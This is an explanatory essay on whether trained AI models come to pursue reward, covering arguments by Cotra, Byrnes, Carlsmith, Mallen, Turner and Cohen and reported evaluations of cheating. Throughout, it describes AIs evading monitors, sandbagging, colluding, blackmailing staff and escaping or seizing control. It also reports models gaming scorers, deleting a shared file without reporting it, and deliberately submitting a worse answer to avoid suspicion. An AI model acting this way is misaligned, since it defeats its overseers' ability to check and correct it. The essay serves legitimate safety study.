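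A commenter asked why Alex couldn't take over only the datacenter, or Magma, and leave everyone else alone. Cotra answered a similar question by saying that AIs that have escaped human control are in effect at war with humanity, because people could physically destroy the computers they run on. She expected some violence, but perhaps no more than when a technologically advanced society has conquered a weaker one. She also thought it quite possible that an AI with overwhelming power would let humanity live, since it would give up very little by doing so. Cohen's prediction is bleaker because the agent he describes would try to get as much energy as possible.

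### If Alex wants something other than reward

Alex Turner, who also disputes Cohen's account, asked Cotra why training with reward would produce a model that values reward. She replied that she was agnostic about what the model in her scenario ultimately values. Her claim was about its behavior, and models with many different motives could play the training game.

She finds it very plausible that Alex would end up with a jumble of other motives, much as people, whom evolution selected for reproduction, ended up wanting companionship, money and prestige. Magma would then be using reward and punishment to try to control something like an advanced alien species. Whatever its motives, Alex could probably get more of what it wanted if Magma didn't control it.

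Cotra allows that Alex might sincerely want to help people. But a kind Alex would have had to deceive its raters as skillfully as an unkind one, or training would have pushed it to change, so its behavior in the lab would give Magma no evidence of its kindness. Alex might also have moral scruples, and Cotra thinks these could limit the harm it did during a takeover. She doubts they would make it accept permanent human control, and she likens such acceptance to Stockholm syndrome.

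This part of the argument makes her conclusion depend less on reward-seeking, but it works best for motives that concern the future. If Alex wanted only a high score on its present task, Magma's control would frustrate few of its interests once the task was over.

### Byrnes on rewards that see only behavior

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, traces the problem to rewards that depend only on an AI's outward behavior and its results. Almost all rewards that developers use are of this kind. Byrnes argues that under such rewards, a penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught lying, and that the AI will learn to avoid getting caught.

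Suppose an AI gets 100 chances to cheat. It gains 1 point each time it cheats unnoticed and loses 1 point each time it is caught, and its monitors catch 90% of attempts. If it never cheats, it scores 0. If it always cheats, it gains 10 points and loses 90, for a total of −80. But if it can tell which 10 attempts the monitors would miss, and cheats only then, it scores 10. So if the AI can predict what the monitors will miss, training rewards it most for cheating selectively.

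Developers could set traps and punish the AI whenever it fell for one. Byrnes thinks this would teach the AI to recognize traps, and compares it to a prisoner who has been harshly punished for several escape attempts. If a riot later left the guards dead and the front door open, nobody would expect him to wait in his cell for the police, because the punishments taught him that those attempts would fail but didn't stop him from wanting to be free.

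Byrnes fears the result would be an AI that would readily and secretly copy itself onto the internet if it were sure of getting away with it. The copy could gather money and computing power for whatever the original wanted. If the original wanted reward, the copy could blackmail the lab's staff into setting the original's reward to the maximum. Byrnes claims only that the AI would want to do this, not that it would ever have a chance to do it without being caught.

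A commenter replied that monitors only have to be good enough that the AI can't systematically exploit them. In the example, this means the AI can't predict which 10 attempts they would miss. Byrnes accepts that AI monitors might keep a similarly capable AI from going far in this direction, but thinks the AI would still learn to care about getting caught.

### The objection from short time limits

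The same commenter raised the more basic objection that any reward covers actions over a limited period, T. Training can favor a scheme only if it increases reward within T, and for current models T is short. The coding model, for example, gets its reward at the end of a session. Smuggling out a copy that spends six months making money would not raise its score for fixing the bug, so training would not reinforce the first steps of that plan.

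Byrnes answered that this is a poor guide to the AI he has in mind, a future system that learns and plans much as a human brain does. People make plans that take decades, and no value of T connects how far ahead they plan to how soon their past rewards arrived. His ten-year-old, for example, has a 30-year career plan.

The example supports Carlsmith's point that a learner can want things far beyond the scope of any reward it has received. It doesn't show that training a language model on short tasks would produce such goals, and Byrnes makes weaker claims about language models. He thinks the short, sealed-off tasks used so far help limit the damage, but worries that developers will give up this protection to make models more capable.

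Peter McCluskey suggested in the comments that Alex would probably care mostly about near-term results. Cotra replied that even if an episode lasts an hour, Magma could give Alex a provisional reward at once and revise it months later, after seeing how the work turned out. Because the reward may still change, Alex has a reason to care what happens after the task is over. Cotra expected developers to revise rewards this way by default, because it would teach Alex to plan further ahead without slowing its training.

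Carl Shulman, whom Cotra credits with introducing her to many of these arguments, argued that if developers revise rewards later, even an AI that does only short tasks has reason to think about who will control the records. It might want to raise all its past scores to the maximum, and it might worry that other AIs would lower its scores as punishment if they took over without its help.

Retroactive correction lengthens the incentivized episode, even when the task itself is short. The argument depends on developers making such corrections. If Magma made every reward final at the end of the task and never trained on that task again, Alex would lose this reason to care about the future.

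### What Cotra assumes and what Cohen assumes

Cotra's argument depends on raters making mistakes that Alex can exploit, whereas Cohen and colleagues' argument holds even though their magic box is always truthful. Cotra must also assume that honesty earns significantly less reward than playing the training game. She concedes that if honesty scored almost as well, training might produce an honest model because honesty is simpler. Finally, she must assume that Alex will keep maximizing reward in situations it has never practiced, such as capturing a datacenter. Cohen and colleagues don't need these last two assumptions because they start with an idealized agent that already plans for reward.

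Cohen's agent has to test the camera hypothesis. Alex can skip this step because its training has already taught it where reward comes from. Cohen's agent must also want reward, while Alex could want almost anything that lasts.

Both arguments depend on an AI that cares about the long run. Cohen assumes such an AI, while Cotra argues that training would produce one, through tasks that require long-range planning and rewards that people revise afterward.

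### What would change Cotra's mind

Cotra said that a flaw in her reasoning would be most likely to change her mind. For example, someone might show that training tends to generalize a model's habits rather than its goals, or that it favors honesty strongly enough to outweigh the extra reward for deception. She had heard people argue that honesty is easier than lying. She replied that people lie when they have enough to gain, as undercover agents do.

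Cotra also described a kind of experiment that would shift her view. Researchers would take a model that can recognize the color red and reward it for approaching red objects. Before training, they would predict that a particular bias in how training works will lead the model to do something else, such as approach purple objects. If researchers made many correct predictions like this in different areas, she would be more confident that they understood when training fails to produce the highest-scoring behavior. She thinks anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is implicitly claiming to understand this.

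In the comments, she suggested another test, in which researchers would train a model to pursue red things and then reward it for pursuing blue ones. If the model kept pursuing red things, it would be more plausible that a model could stay honest even when dishonesty earned more reward. She added that skeptics of her story probably wouldn't accept this as a fair test.

In 2022 Cotra doubted that she could learn much from experiments on existing models, because those models lacked the creativity and self-knowledge to play the training game. She compared such experiments to aliens studying mice to find out whether the approaching humans were dangerous. That comparison is much weaker now, because the agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of July 2026 knew enough about their situation to try to fool the scorer.

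## The argument that a reward-seeking AI would want little and be comparatively safe

An on-episode reward-seeker wants reward for its own sake but only for its current episode, so unlike the agents that Cohen and Cotra describe, it has no long future to protect. Carlsmith finds this kind of AI less frightening than a schemer, which performs well in training to gain power later. Whether training would produce such a short-sighted AI is a separate question.

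Carlsmith accepts that an on-episode reward-seeker would try to seize control of the reward process if it had the opportunity and could get more reward that way. But he argues that people can avoid giving it the opportunity, as long as their monitoring and security stay strong enough for the AIs they are dealing with. He is mainly discussing AIs around the human level, which might be too weak to take over but capable enough to do valuable safety research.

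Alex Mallen makes a similar argument in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, 2026). Fitness-seekers are AIs that want reward or something close to it, such as being the model that developers choose to deploy. Mallen claims that people could control fitness-seekers somewhat more easily than schemers, and over a wider range of capability. But Mallen thinks a vastly superhuman fitness-seeker would probably escape human control, because at that level force might be the most reliable way to get even what people would happily provide.

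### Small aims and short deadlines

Carlsmith points out that if no human or AI could seize the reward process or take over for at least six months, a reward-seeker whose episode ended sooner would gain nothing by working toward a takeover, while a schemer could start preparing today. The reward-seeker might even tell people about other AIs' takeover plans if doing so raised its reward.

A deadline also limits how much an AI has to gain. Carlsmith contrasts an AI that wants to maximize paperclips across all of time and space with one that has to make between three and five paperclips by 5 p.m. today. The second AI can get more than 99% of the best possible outcome without doing anything destructive. Cohen's agent would still use all the energy it could get to secure the last fraction of a percent. Carlsmith accepts that a modest goal can lead to extreme behavior, as in Bostrom's example of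 an AI that aims to make a million paperclips, but he thinks this is less likely if the AI isn't arbitrarily powerful.

Mallen calls many fitness-seekers cheaply satisfied, meaning that they wouldn't take any substantial risk with what they have to get more, and that what they have is easy for people to provide. If the coding model only wants a passing score on its current bug, developers can satisfy it by changing one entry in a database, whereas satisfying a paperclip maximizer would require giving up everything else. Mallen therefore sees room for deals with fitness-seekers, including satiation, in which developers give an AI most of what it wants as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously.

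These reasons for comfort weaken as episodes get longer. Carlsmith thinks an AI that cares only about its current episode could still hide its aims or attempt a takeover if the episode were long enough. For example, it might pretend to be harmless for months so that people don't shut it down before the episode ends. Developers who want AIs to run long projects may well train them on long episodes.

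Carlsmith also describes a closely related AI that wants nobody to ever edit the recorded reward for its task, so it would have a reason to hold power indefinitely. He doesn't count it as an on-episode reward-seeker, but he warns that developers might accidentally create this kind of AI if they revise old rewards, as Cotra expected Magma to do.

Undermining its developers is also more useful to an AI whose job is to advance the whole field of AI than to one with a small budget and a narrow technical problem. Redwood Research suggests that developers could split large projects among many AIs that each care only about their own part. The AIs would probably work together less well, much as bureaucracy makes human organizations less efficient.

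### Why one copy would report another

Developers often run many copies of a model at once. Unlike copies of a schemer that share a long-term goal, copies of an on-episode reward-seeker have no reason to protect one another, because one copy gets nothing from another copy's score.

Suppose developers have one copy of the coding model fix bugs and reward a second copy for accurately reporting whether the first one cheats. If the first copy rewrites its grading script, the second can expect a good score for reporting it. If the second copy keeps quiet, it gains nothing from the first copy's success, and it risks a bad score if people find the tampering and use the case in training. Reporting is therefore the better choice for the second copy even if people check only one case in a hundred.

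Researchers call this arrangement untrusted monitoring, because they can't assume that the monitor is trustworthy. Redwood Research suggests that Cotra's story about Alex might have ended differently if Magma had used it. The essay also identifies two ways untrusted monitoring could fail. First, the copy being monitored might become capable of attacks too subtle for people to recognize even after careful inspection. The monitor would then have no reason to expect a reward for reporting them.

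The other is that the first copy might talk the monitor into staying quiet, perhaps by promising to reward it after a takeover. The promise would be fairly believable, since an AI that controlled the reward system could very easily keep its promise. Developers could delete the monitor's records so that nobody could later reward that run, but Mallen isn't sure how much this would help.

Copies also stop being selfish if developers reward them for a shared result. For example, a company might keep training its AIs while they work, and score every action by how much it helped the whole deployment succeed. Redwood Research warns that the AI might then treat the deployment as one episode, which would give its copies a reason to work together against their developers.

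### Why it can't wait for a better moment

Cotra suggested that fear of discovery might keep a model with long-term aims from cheating, but might not deter one that cared about short-term reward. An on-episode reward-seeker has no reason to wait for a better opportunity next year, because its episode will be over by then. Suppose the coding model is almost out of time and its tests are still failing. It could try to break into the grading machine, though people would probably discover this the following week. An on-episode reward-seeker would lose its only chance at reward by doing nothing, and it wouldn't care about being discovered after its episode had ended.

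Redwood Research therefore expects developers to see brazen attempts of this kind before fitness-seekers become capable enough to be a serious danger. These attempts may not show exactly what is wrong with an AI, because a schemer might cheat on tests too. The attempts might also never look serious enough to persuade developers to stop. Mallen thinks much of the risk comes from developers who already know that their AIs are probably misaligned and use them anyway.

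The AI's short horizon also affects how willing it is to show what it can do. Carlsmith imagines developers who want to know whether anyone could hack a certain computer and make a blue banana appear on its screen. They couldn't do it themselves, but they can easily see whether the banana appears. An on-episode reward-seeker would try its best because it gets a high reward only if it succeeds. A schemer might fail on purpose (known as sandbagging) so that developers underestimate its hacking skills.

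Carlsmith worries even more that schemers would sabotage safety efforts long before they could take over, for example by hiding flaws in a lab's security code that they could later use to escape. He compares two programmers whose boss doesn't understand software. One writes buggy programs that look impressive, and the other writes programs that secretly steal from the company. The boss might miss both problems, but the second is much worse. He expects on-episode reward-seekers to behave mostly like the first programmer, while schemers might do both. Work that only looks good can still contribute to a catastrophe if people rely on it for safety.

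The difference between a schemer and a reward-seeker may be smaller in practice. A schemer gives up some reward whenever it sandbags, and if it were caught, people would have a warning and an example to study. Carlsmith allows that a cautious schemer might never risk sandbagging while people were still in control, which would make it about as safe as a reward-seeker during that period.

### How an honest test works

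A capable AI may learn to recognize traps, as Cotra and Byrnes warned. An honest test avoids this problem because the testers tell the AI the truth about its situation and give it an incentive to reveal what it wants.

For example, developers could put the coding model on an isolated computer, give it control of everything that determines its reward, and promise to let the resulting score stand. An on-episode reward-seeker should set its score to the maximum. It may realize that the developers will then refuse to deploy it, but that would happen after the episode, which it doesn't care about. In another version Carlsmith describes, developers give the AI credible evidence that they will reward it for being dishonest or harmful in this one episode, and see whether it behaves that way.

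The test works less well on schemers. Developers know that a reward-seeker wants reward, but they don't know what a schemer wants. They could let a schemer use a secure group of computers however it likes, but it might want something those computers can't provide. It might also expect to get far more by keeping its aims secret until it can escape. A model that leaves its score alone could therefore be a schemer, or it could just want to fix the bug.

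A positive result would be more informative. Carlsmith argues that developers who confirmed they had an on-episode reward-seeker would know what it wanted and which incentives it would respond to. They could then use it for work they could check, as long as they kept control of the reward. Mallen adds that a reward-seeker with a slight desire for long-term power would probably still take the offer, because the immediate reward would outweigh that desire. The same slight desire might make it sabotage safety work if it would lose little reward by doing so, so a positive result wouldn't rule out sabotage.

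### Why an honest test may fail

The AI might not believe the offer. It could suspect that the developers will interrupt as soon as it changes its score and then train it not to do that again. Suppose the coding model expects a reward of 0.8 for honest work. Taking the offer would earn it 1 if the offer is genuine and 0 if it is a trick, so it should accept only if it is more than 80% sure that the offer is genuine. On a task it had no hope of completing, even a slight chance would be enough.

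Redwood Research suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the AI to trust them, but says both approaches might fail. The developers also have to offer what the AI wants. Carlsmith considers an AI that cares about how training changes its weights, not about the logged score. If developers plan to train the AI against any tampering they see in the test, tampering would get it the opposite of what it wants, so the AI would leave the score alone and appear to pass.

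If the AI takes the offer, its developers might be tempted to punish it, as Magma punished Alex. The AI could then learn that such offers are false, and it would pass later tests even though it still wanted reward.

Training against bad results might also favor an influence-seeker, which Mallen defines as an AI that wants to keep influencing how the model behaves. It would give up reward on a test if taking the reward might lead developers to replace it. Even without punishing the AI for its answers, developers who keep adjusting their training methods until the honest tests show no problems may end up selecting an AI that hides its aims better.

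Honest tests are therefore most useful when developers keep the results out of training, but that could be difficult. If each new model fails, developers can deploy an AI they know is misaligned, fall behind their competitors, or train against the warning signs. Mallen expects competition to push some of them toward the last option.

### Caring about one action at a time

An AI might have an even narrower aim than reward for its current episode. Redwood Research uses the term "return-on-the-action seeker" for an AI that cares only about the return on its current action, which excludes any earlier reward.

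Suppose the coding model runs 400 commands, and developers score its plan after command 100 and its finished patch after command 400. Without discounting, the return on command 50 is r₁₀₀ + r₄₀₀, while the return on command 250 is r₄₀₀. At command 250, the AI would not care about the plan's score. It would ruin the record of that score if doing so raised the patch's score even slightly.

This difference disappears when the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is standard for language models. A return-on-the-action seeker then behaves exactly like an on-episode reward-seeker, so training can't select between them. Mallen thinks the narrower aim is somewhat less plausible when each action is a single token, because the AI would have little computation to work out what maximizes each token's return.

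A return-on-the-action seeker might be safer because it could hardly take over the world with one action. A takeover would need many actions, each of which served its own return. The early actions would carry much of the risk, and when a later action finally gained control of the reward system, the AI would have no selfish reason to reward the earlier ones. At each step, the AI would also prefer to leave the dangerous actions to other steps.

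Mallen finds this only slightly reassuring. Once the AI controlled the reward system, it could reward every earlier action with almost no effort. Even slight concern for those actions, or a general habit of repaying favors when doing so takes little effort, might be enough to make the AI cooperate across them.

### Cohen's boxed agent

The sealed room that Cohen described to the Center for AI Policy comes from BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), a formal design in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021). The agent prints text on a screen, and an operator in the room types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator leaves early, any remaining turns get a reward of 0, and a time limit keeps the operator from extending an episode forever.

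The agent sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions for a whole episode, and does this more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues assume that the true description of the world is among those the agent considers. They prove that the agent then relies on the mentor less and less, and eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. If the operator gave the agent enough information about cancer, for example, it might propose new treatments.

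The sealed room makes outside power useless to the agent, but the agent might not learn this. Its rewards are stored in computer memory, which people can change. The agent might wonder whether it could trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that would alter the stored reward. If nobody has tampered with the memory, the agent can't tell whether reward is what the operator gave or what the memory contains, which is the same problem as the box and the camera.

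Cohen and colleagues try to solve this problem by making the agent prefer descriptions of the world that use little memory during an episode. A description in which outside events can affect the current episode's reward should need extra memory to track them, while a simpler one can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. If this assumption about memory is right, they can make it as likely as they want that the agent will eventually use only descriptions in which outside power is useless, by making the preference for low memory use strong enough.

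There is little evidence for the assumption. Cohen and colleagues found that successful agents in ten simulated tasks tended to use larger neural networks when the environment was larger. They call this preliminary evidence, and it doesn't test whether describing a room takes less memory than describing the room and its surroundings. The guarantee also applies only eventually. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), an earlier version of the work, gives only informal reasons to expect the agent to be safe before then. Nobody can run BoMAI either, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

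Even a boxed agent could mislead its operator, since it earns reward for answers that seem convincing. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people could discover the errors and try again.

### Training on approval instead of results

*MONA* describes a more practical way to keep horizons short, which researchers at Google DeepMind tested on language models. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, MONA ignores later rewards and looks only at the reward for the current step, which has two parts:

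r_MONA = r_I + r_A

The reward for each step has two parts. The first, r_I, is the immediate reward. The second, r_A, is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what the step leads to. An agent can still learn to follow a long plan, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer. It gains nothing from a step whose only benefit is to set up a trick for later.

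In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very easy tests and code that did little more than pass them. With MONA and the same rewards, its code scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

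In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications and then used only its summaries to decide which ones to approve. The researchers invented the data so that an applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. They penalized any mention of nationality in the summaries. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model signaled the nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably, but raised doubts about an English applicant with the same income and expenses. The model trained with MONA didn't do this and got about 70% of the decisions right.

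The team also used the simulated world in which an agent can block a camera and push extra boxes into a hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the team's released data that ordinary reinforcement learning produced reward hacking 91.5% of the time and the intended behavior 7.7% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn what to approve. The best version still produced no hacking, but it produced the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agent for just 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may have needed more training.

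MONA's protection depends on approval that isn't based on results. When the DeepMind team had a second model finish each loan decision and used the outcome as the approval, the first model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. According to the team's *MONA* blog post, the coding model sometimes wrote a long list of if-else statements to detect each test. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough that people can judge it and that it can't do unacceptable harm on its own.

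MONA can also make a model less capable. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo made a brilliant move that at first looked like a mistake to expert players, so an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. In 2025 the team advised against using MONA on the models of the time and presented it as an option for much more capable ones.

These experiments measured what the models learned to do, so they don't show that the models wanted reward or cared only about the current step. Redwood Research notes that MONA favors AIs that care about the return on a single action but doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. The DeepMind team similarly recognizes that an agent might acquire long-term goals that its training never encouraged, and then choose a step that commits its future selves to pursuing them.

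## Whether language models pursue reward at all

The predictions that an AI would seize its reward channel and that people could satisfy it cheaply both concern an AI that wants reward. A language model can receive a lot of reward without wanting it. Suppose a coding model can't get its tests to pass, so it edits the test file. It may want the score, or it may want to finish the job and count passing tests as finishing. It may also have picked up a habit of editing tests in training, or mistakenly think its developers would approve. If it wants the score, developers could satisfy it by writing a number into a database. That wouldn't satisfy a model that wants the job finished, and a model acting out of habit may not have a desire to satisfy.

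### Turner's argument that reward builds habits

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes how a trained system makes decisions but need not become its goal. Turner defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses to get reward without finishing the task rather than finish the task without getting reward. Turner saw no good reason to expect reinforcement learning to produce such agents by default.

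Turner imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. At the moment of each press the AI is probably processing trash and cans, so the reward strengthens computations such as "if there is trash in view, grab it". If the AI later learned what the button does, it would press it for the reward only if training had already strengthened thoughts about getting reward, rather than just thoughts about trash. Pressing would also gradually turn it into an AI that presses buttons and neglects trash, so an AI that cares about trash has a reason to leave the button alone. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner contributed to the argument, pointed out that such an AI might still want control of the button to stop people from changing its values. That would be a grab for power, as in Cotra's story, but not for the sake of reward.

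Turner argues that training selects for whatever goes along with reward just as strongly as it selects for getting reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selection for reward is also selection for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim. Turner also discounts the theorems that say a reinforcement learner will find the policy with the most reward, because they assume that the agent explores far more thoroughly than any sensible agent would. A person can avoid addiction by choosing not to try drugs, for example, even if drugs would be very rewarding.

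The argument depends on thoughts about reward being rare early in training. An agent that starts from nothing has no more reason to think "this will bring reward" than "this will make the wall blue", so training has no such thought to strengthen. A language model, however, is first trained on human writing of all kinds, including writing about rewards and graders, so it can produce thoughts about reward from the start of reinforcement learning. In 2025 Turner acknowledged missing this in 2022, and said that training on human feedback may well reinforce such thoughts. Turner had already noted that varied training could favor them, because a thought about reward can help with both mazes and sonnets, while a maze-solving habit helps only with mazes. Turner now considers the question empirical.

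### Cohen's reply and how far it carries

Cohen replied to this argument with the example of an agent that keeps landing in unfamiliar video games. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen concedes that an agent could become superhuman at chess just by trying to win, without considering where its reward comes from. It couldn't do this in an unfamiliar game, where it would first have to work out what earns points. Cohen expects an agent that finds working this out effective in new games to try it elsewhere and find that it works there too.

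Someone who disagreed on Twitter said that people start a new game with expectations about what success looks like and adjust them as they play. Cohen replied that when reward measures success, adjusting those expectations is the same as working out what produces reward.

Cohen also rejects the comparison with people, because people have drives that reward didn't teach them, such as an attraction to others that appears before any sexual experience. Their lack of interest in maximizing dopamine is therefore weak evidence about a system trained only by reward. But language models aren't trained only by reward either. They first learn to imitate human text, which could give them aims that reward didn't create. By Cohen's reasoning, it is then less certain that they would pursue reward than that a pure reinforcement learner would.

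The video games also give more feedback than a language model's training does. The game-playing agent sees its points and gets 49 more tries, while the coding model usually gets one reward, after it has finished, and may never see it. The coding model also has written instructions and can often score well by following them. Cohen's reply applies best when the instructions leave the scoring unclear and the model gets some feedback as it works. For example, it might run the tests it can see and try to guess what the hidden ones check.

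In such tasks, training would reward a model for working out what its grader wants. But models with other aims could use this skill too. A student who only wants to become a doctor still studies what examiners tend to ask. Cohen's reply is therefore good evidence that a capable model will be able to aim at reward, but weaker evidence that it will want reward for its own sake.

### Different motives with the same training record

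*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to compare the possible motives. In this model, a motive is a tendency to choose actions that the AI expects to bring about a certain result, which can be anything from long-term power to a closing bracket after every opening one. A motive gains influence over the AI if it leads to behavior that training strengthens.

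Suppose the coding model has to fix 100 bugs, and the tests for 10 of them are faulty and reject a correct fix. A model that wants only working code passes 90. A reward-seeker notices the faulty tests, writes code to satisfy them, and passes all 100. A schemer also passes all 100, because it needs a high score to survive training and reach a position of power. A model with a patchwork of narrower drives could do the same if, for example, it liked working code and had a separate habit of satisfying odd-looking tests. The last three models earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor any of them over the others during training.

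Reward-seekers, schemers and patchworks could behave very differently after training. Mallen and Shlegeris think a reward-seeker would probably keep following whatever its new situation rewards, while a schemer would try to gain power. A patchwork might do almost anything, depending on what is in it. Some patchworks would behave much as they did in training, and others would take over the world if they had the chance.

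Since the record can't settle the matter, other features of training have to. Mallen and Shlegeris consider several:

- Reward-seeking and scheming may be simpler for a network to represent than a patchwork, since a single aim can guide every task.
- There are far more possible schemers than reward-seekers, because almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to scheme.
- A habit takes less computation than reasoning about reward, and reasoning about reward takes less than working out how reward serves a distant goal. This favors patchworks first and reward-seekers second.
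- A schemer that spends all of training chasing reward might lose its original goal from disuse and end up as a reward-seeker.

New kinds of tasks make a patchwork of separate drives less likely. When a model has no habit that fits a task but can predict what would score well, training strengthens the general aim that guides its actions. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way language models learn general patterns of text instead of memorizing each document. But if developers use only a handful of reward schemes, one drive for each scheme might be enough.

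The model that wants only working code may also survive training, despite its 90 passes. Current models are far from getting the highest possible reward, and many probably finish training without ever trying tricks that would have earned them more. A later essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says the most important thing missing from that selection model is the effect of an AI's own reflection on what it wants.

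### How often models cheat

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that models from several developers were exploiting bugs in its scoring code or subverting the setup of its tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that the models showed awareness that users wouldn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. This is evidence that the models hadn't simply misunderstood what users wanted, although a model might recognize a trick as cheating when asked, without having considered this while working. The behavior could still come from a desire for the score, a desire to finish the task, or a habit, and this evidence doesn't show which.

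*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in four scenarios, including a chess game and a machine learning task adapted from METR. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often even after being told not to. Misunderstanding is even less likely when cheating is explicitly banned, but a strong habit or a strong drive to finish the job could override the instruction.

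A year later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard agent software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR trusts its test. The gap shows how much cheating can distort a measurement, but it does not explain why the model cheats.

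AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in tests where a model has to find hidden text by hacking a target system. It counted as cheating any shortcut that broke the rules or went outside the task's limits. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. The models searched online for solutions, attacked systems they weren't supposed to touch and probed the evaluation software for answers. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute's conclusion that how a model cheats depends substantially on the details of its training, including its alignment training, and not just on its raw ability.

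When AISI asked the models about their cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed. AISI suggests that some of them may have misunderstood the rules. It is therefore less confident than METR was in 2025 that the models knew they were cheating. Asking the models can't settle this, because a model that misread the rules would sincerely deny cheating, and a model that wants reward might also deny it if it expects a denial to score better.

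The widest comparison comes from *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8%. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% each and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%.

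Gray Swan's measure covers more than attempts to fool a scorer. In one case Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. An agent that only wanted to finish its task would have done the same. A careless habit or a wrong guess about what the team would accept could also explain the behavior.

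A low rate of cheating doesn't rule out reward-seeking either. GPT-6.2 Astra might cheat so rarely because it wants to do what its users ask, or because it expects graders to penalize cheating.

### What models reason about their graders

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can check whether they think about the grader. Bronson Schoen of the evaluation group Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI did this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of a task, as when a tabletop game player uses knowledge that their character wouldn't have. They studied versions of o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning meant to make it more capable, before any safety training.

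Metagaming increased over this stretch, both in tests for misaligned behavior and in hard engineering tasks. In the misalignment tests, the share of responses in which the model said it suspected an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though its training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in one test metagaming became much more common while reasoning length hardly changed. The model also searched its files for a grader more often. In one response, it wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation".

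The released version of o3, which had been through safety training, still metagamed in some of these tests:

| Test | Late in capabilities training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Answering questions when a high score would block deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Recording values that exceed a required limit | 54.9% | 2.7% |

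In the last of these tests, misaligned actions such as falsifying the log also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or learned to stop mentioning the grader. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the models' turns.

This evidence counts against blind habit, since a model that speculates about hidden tests is at least representing a grader. It is weaker evidence about the model's goals. In several tests, the rate of misaligned actions hardly changed while metagaming rose, and successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout training. A model might think about the grader to work out what finishing the task means or what its developers intended. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes the same model's reasoning as so full of guesses about what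 "they" want it to think that a reader could find support for nearly any interpretation.

Models also make mistakes about what graders are measuring. When GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work this out in one of Apollo Research's tests, it was completely wrong about 70% of the time, according to the news site Forkast. A model that misjudges its grader could pursue reward and still do things that no grader would reward, so low-scoring behavior doesn't show that a model isn't pursuing reward.

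Written reasoning can also leave the grader out. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had, which might mean that it noticed less or that it said less. Anthropic has tried to get around this by examining models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues summarize findings from three of the company's 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models:

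- For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one.
- Claude Fable 5 represented easily exploited training environments differently from others, and the difference grew over training. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward.
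- Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

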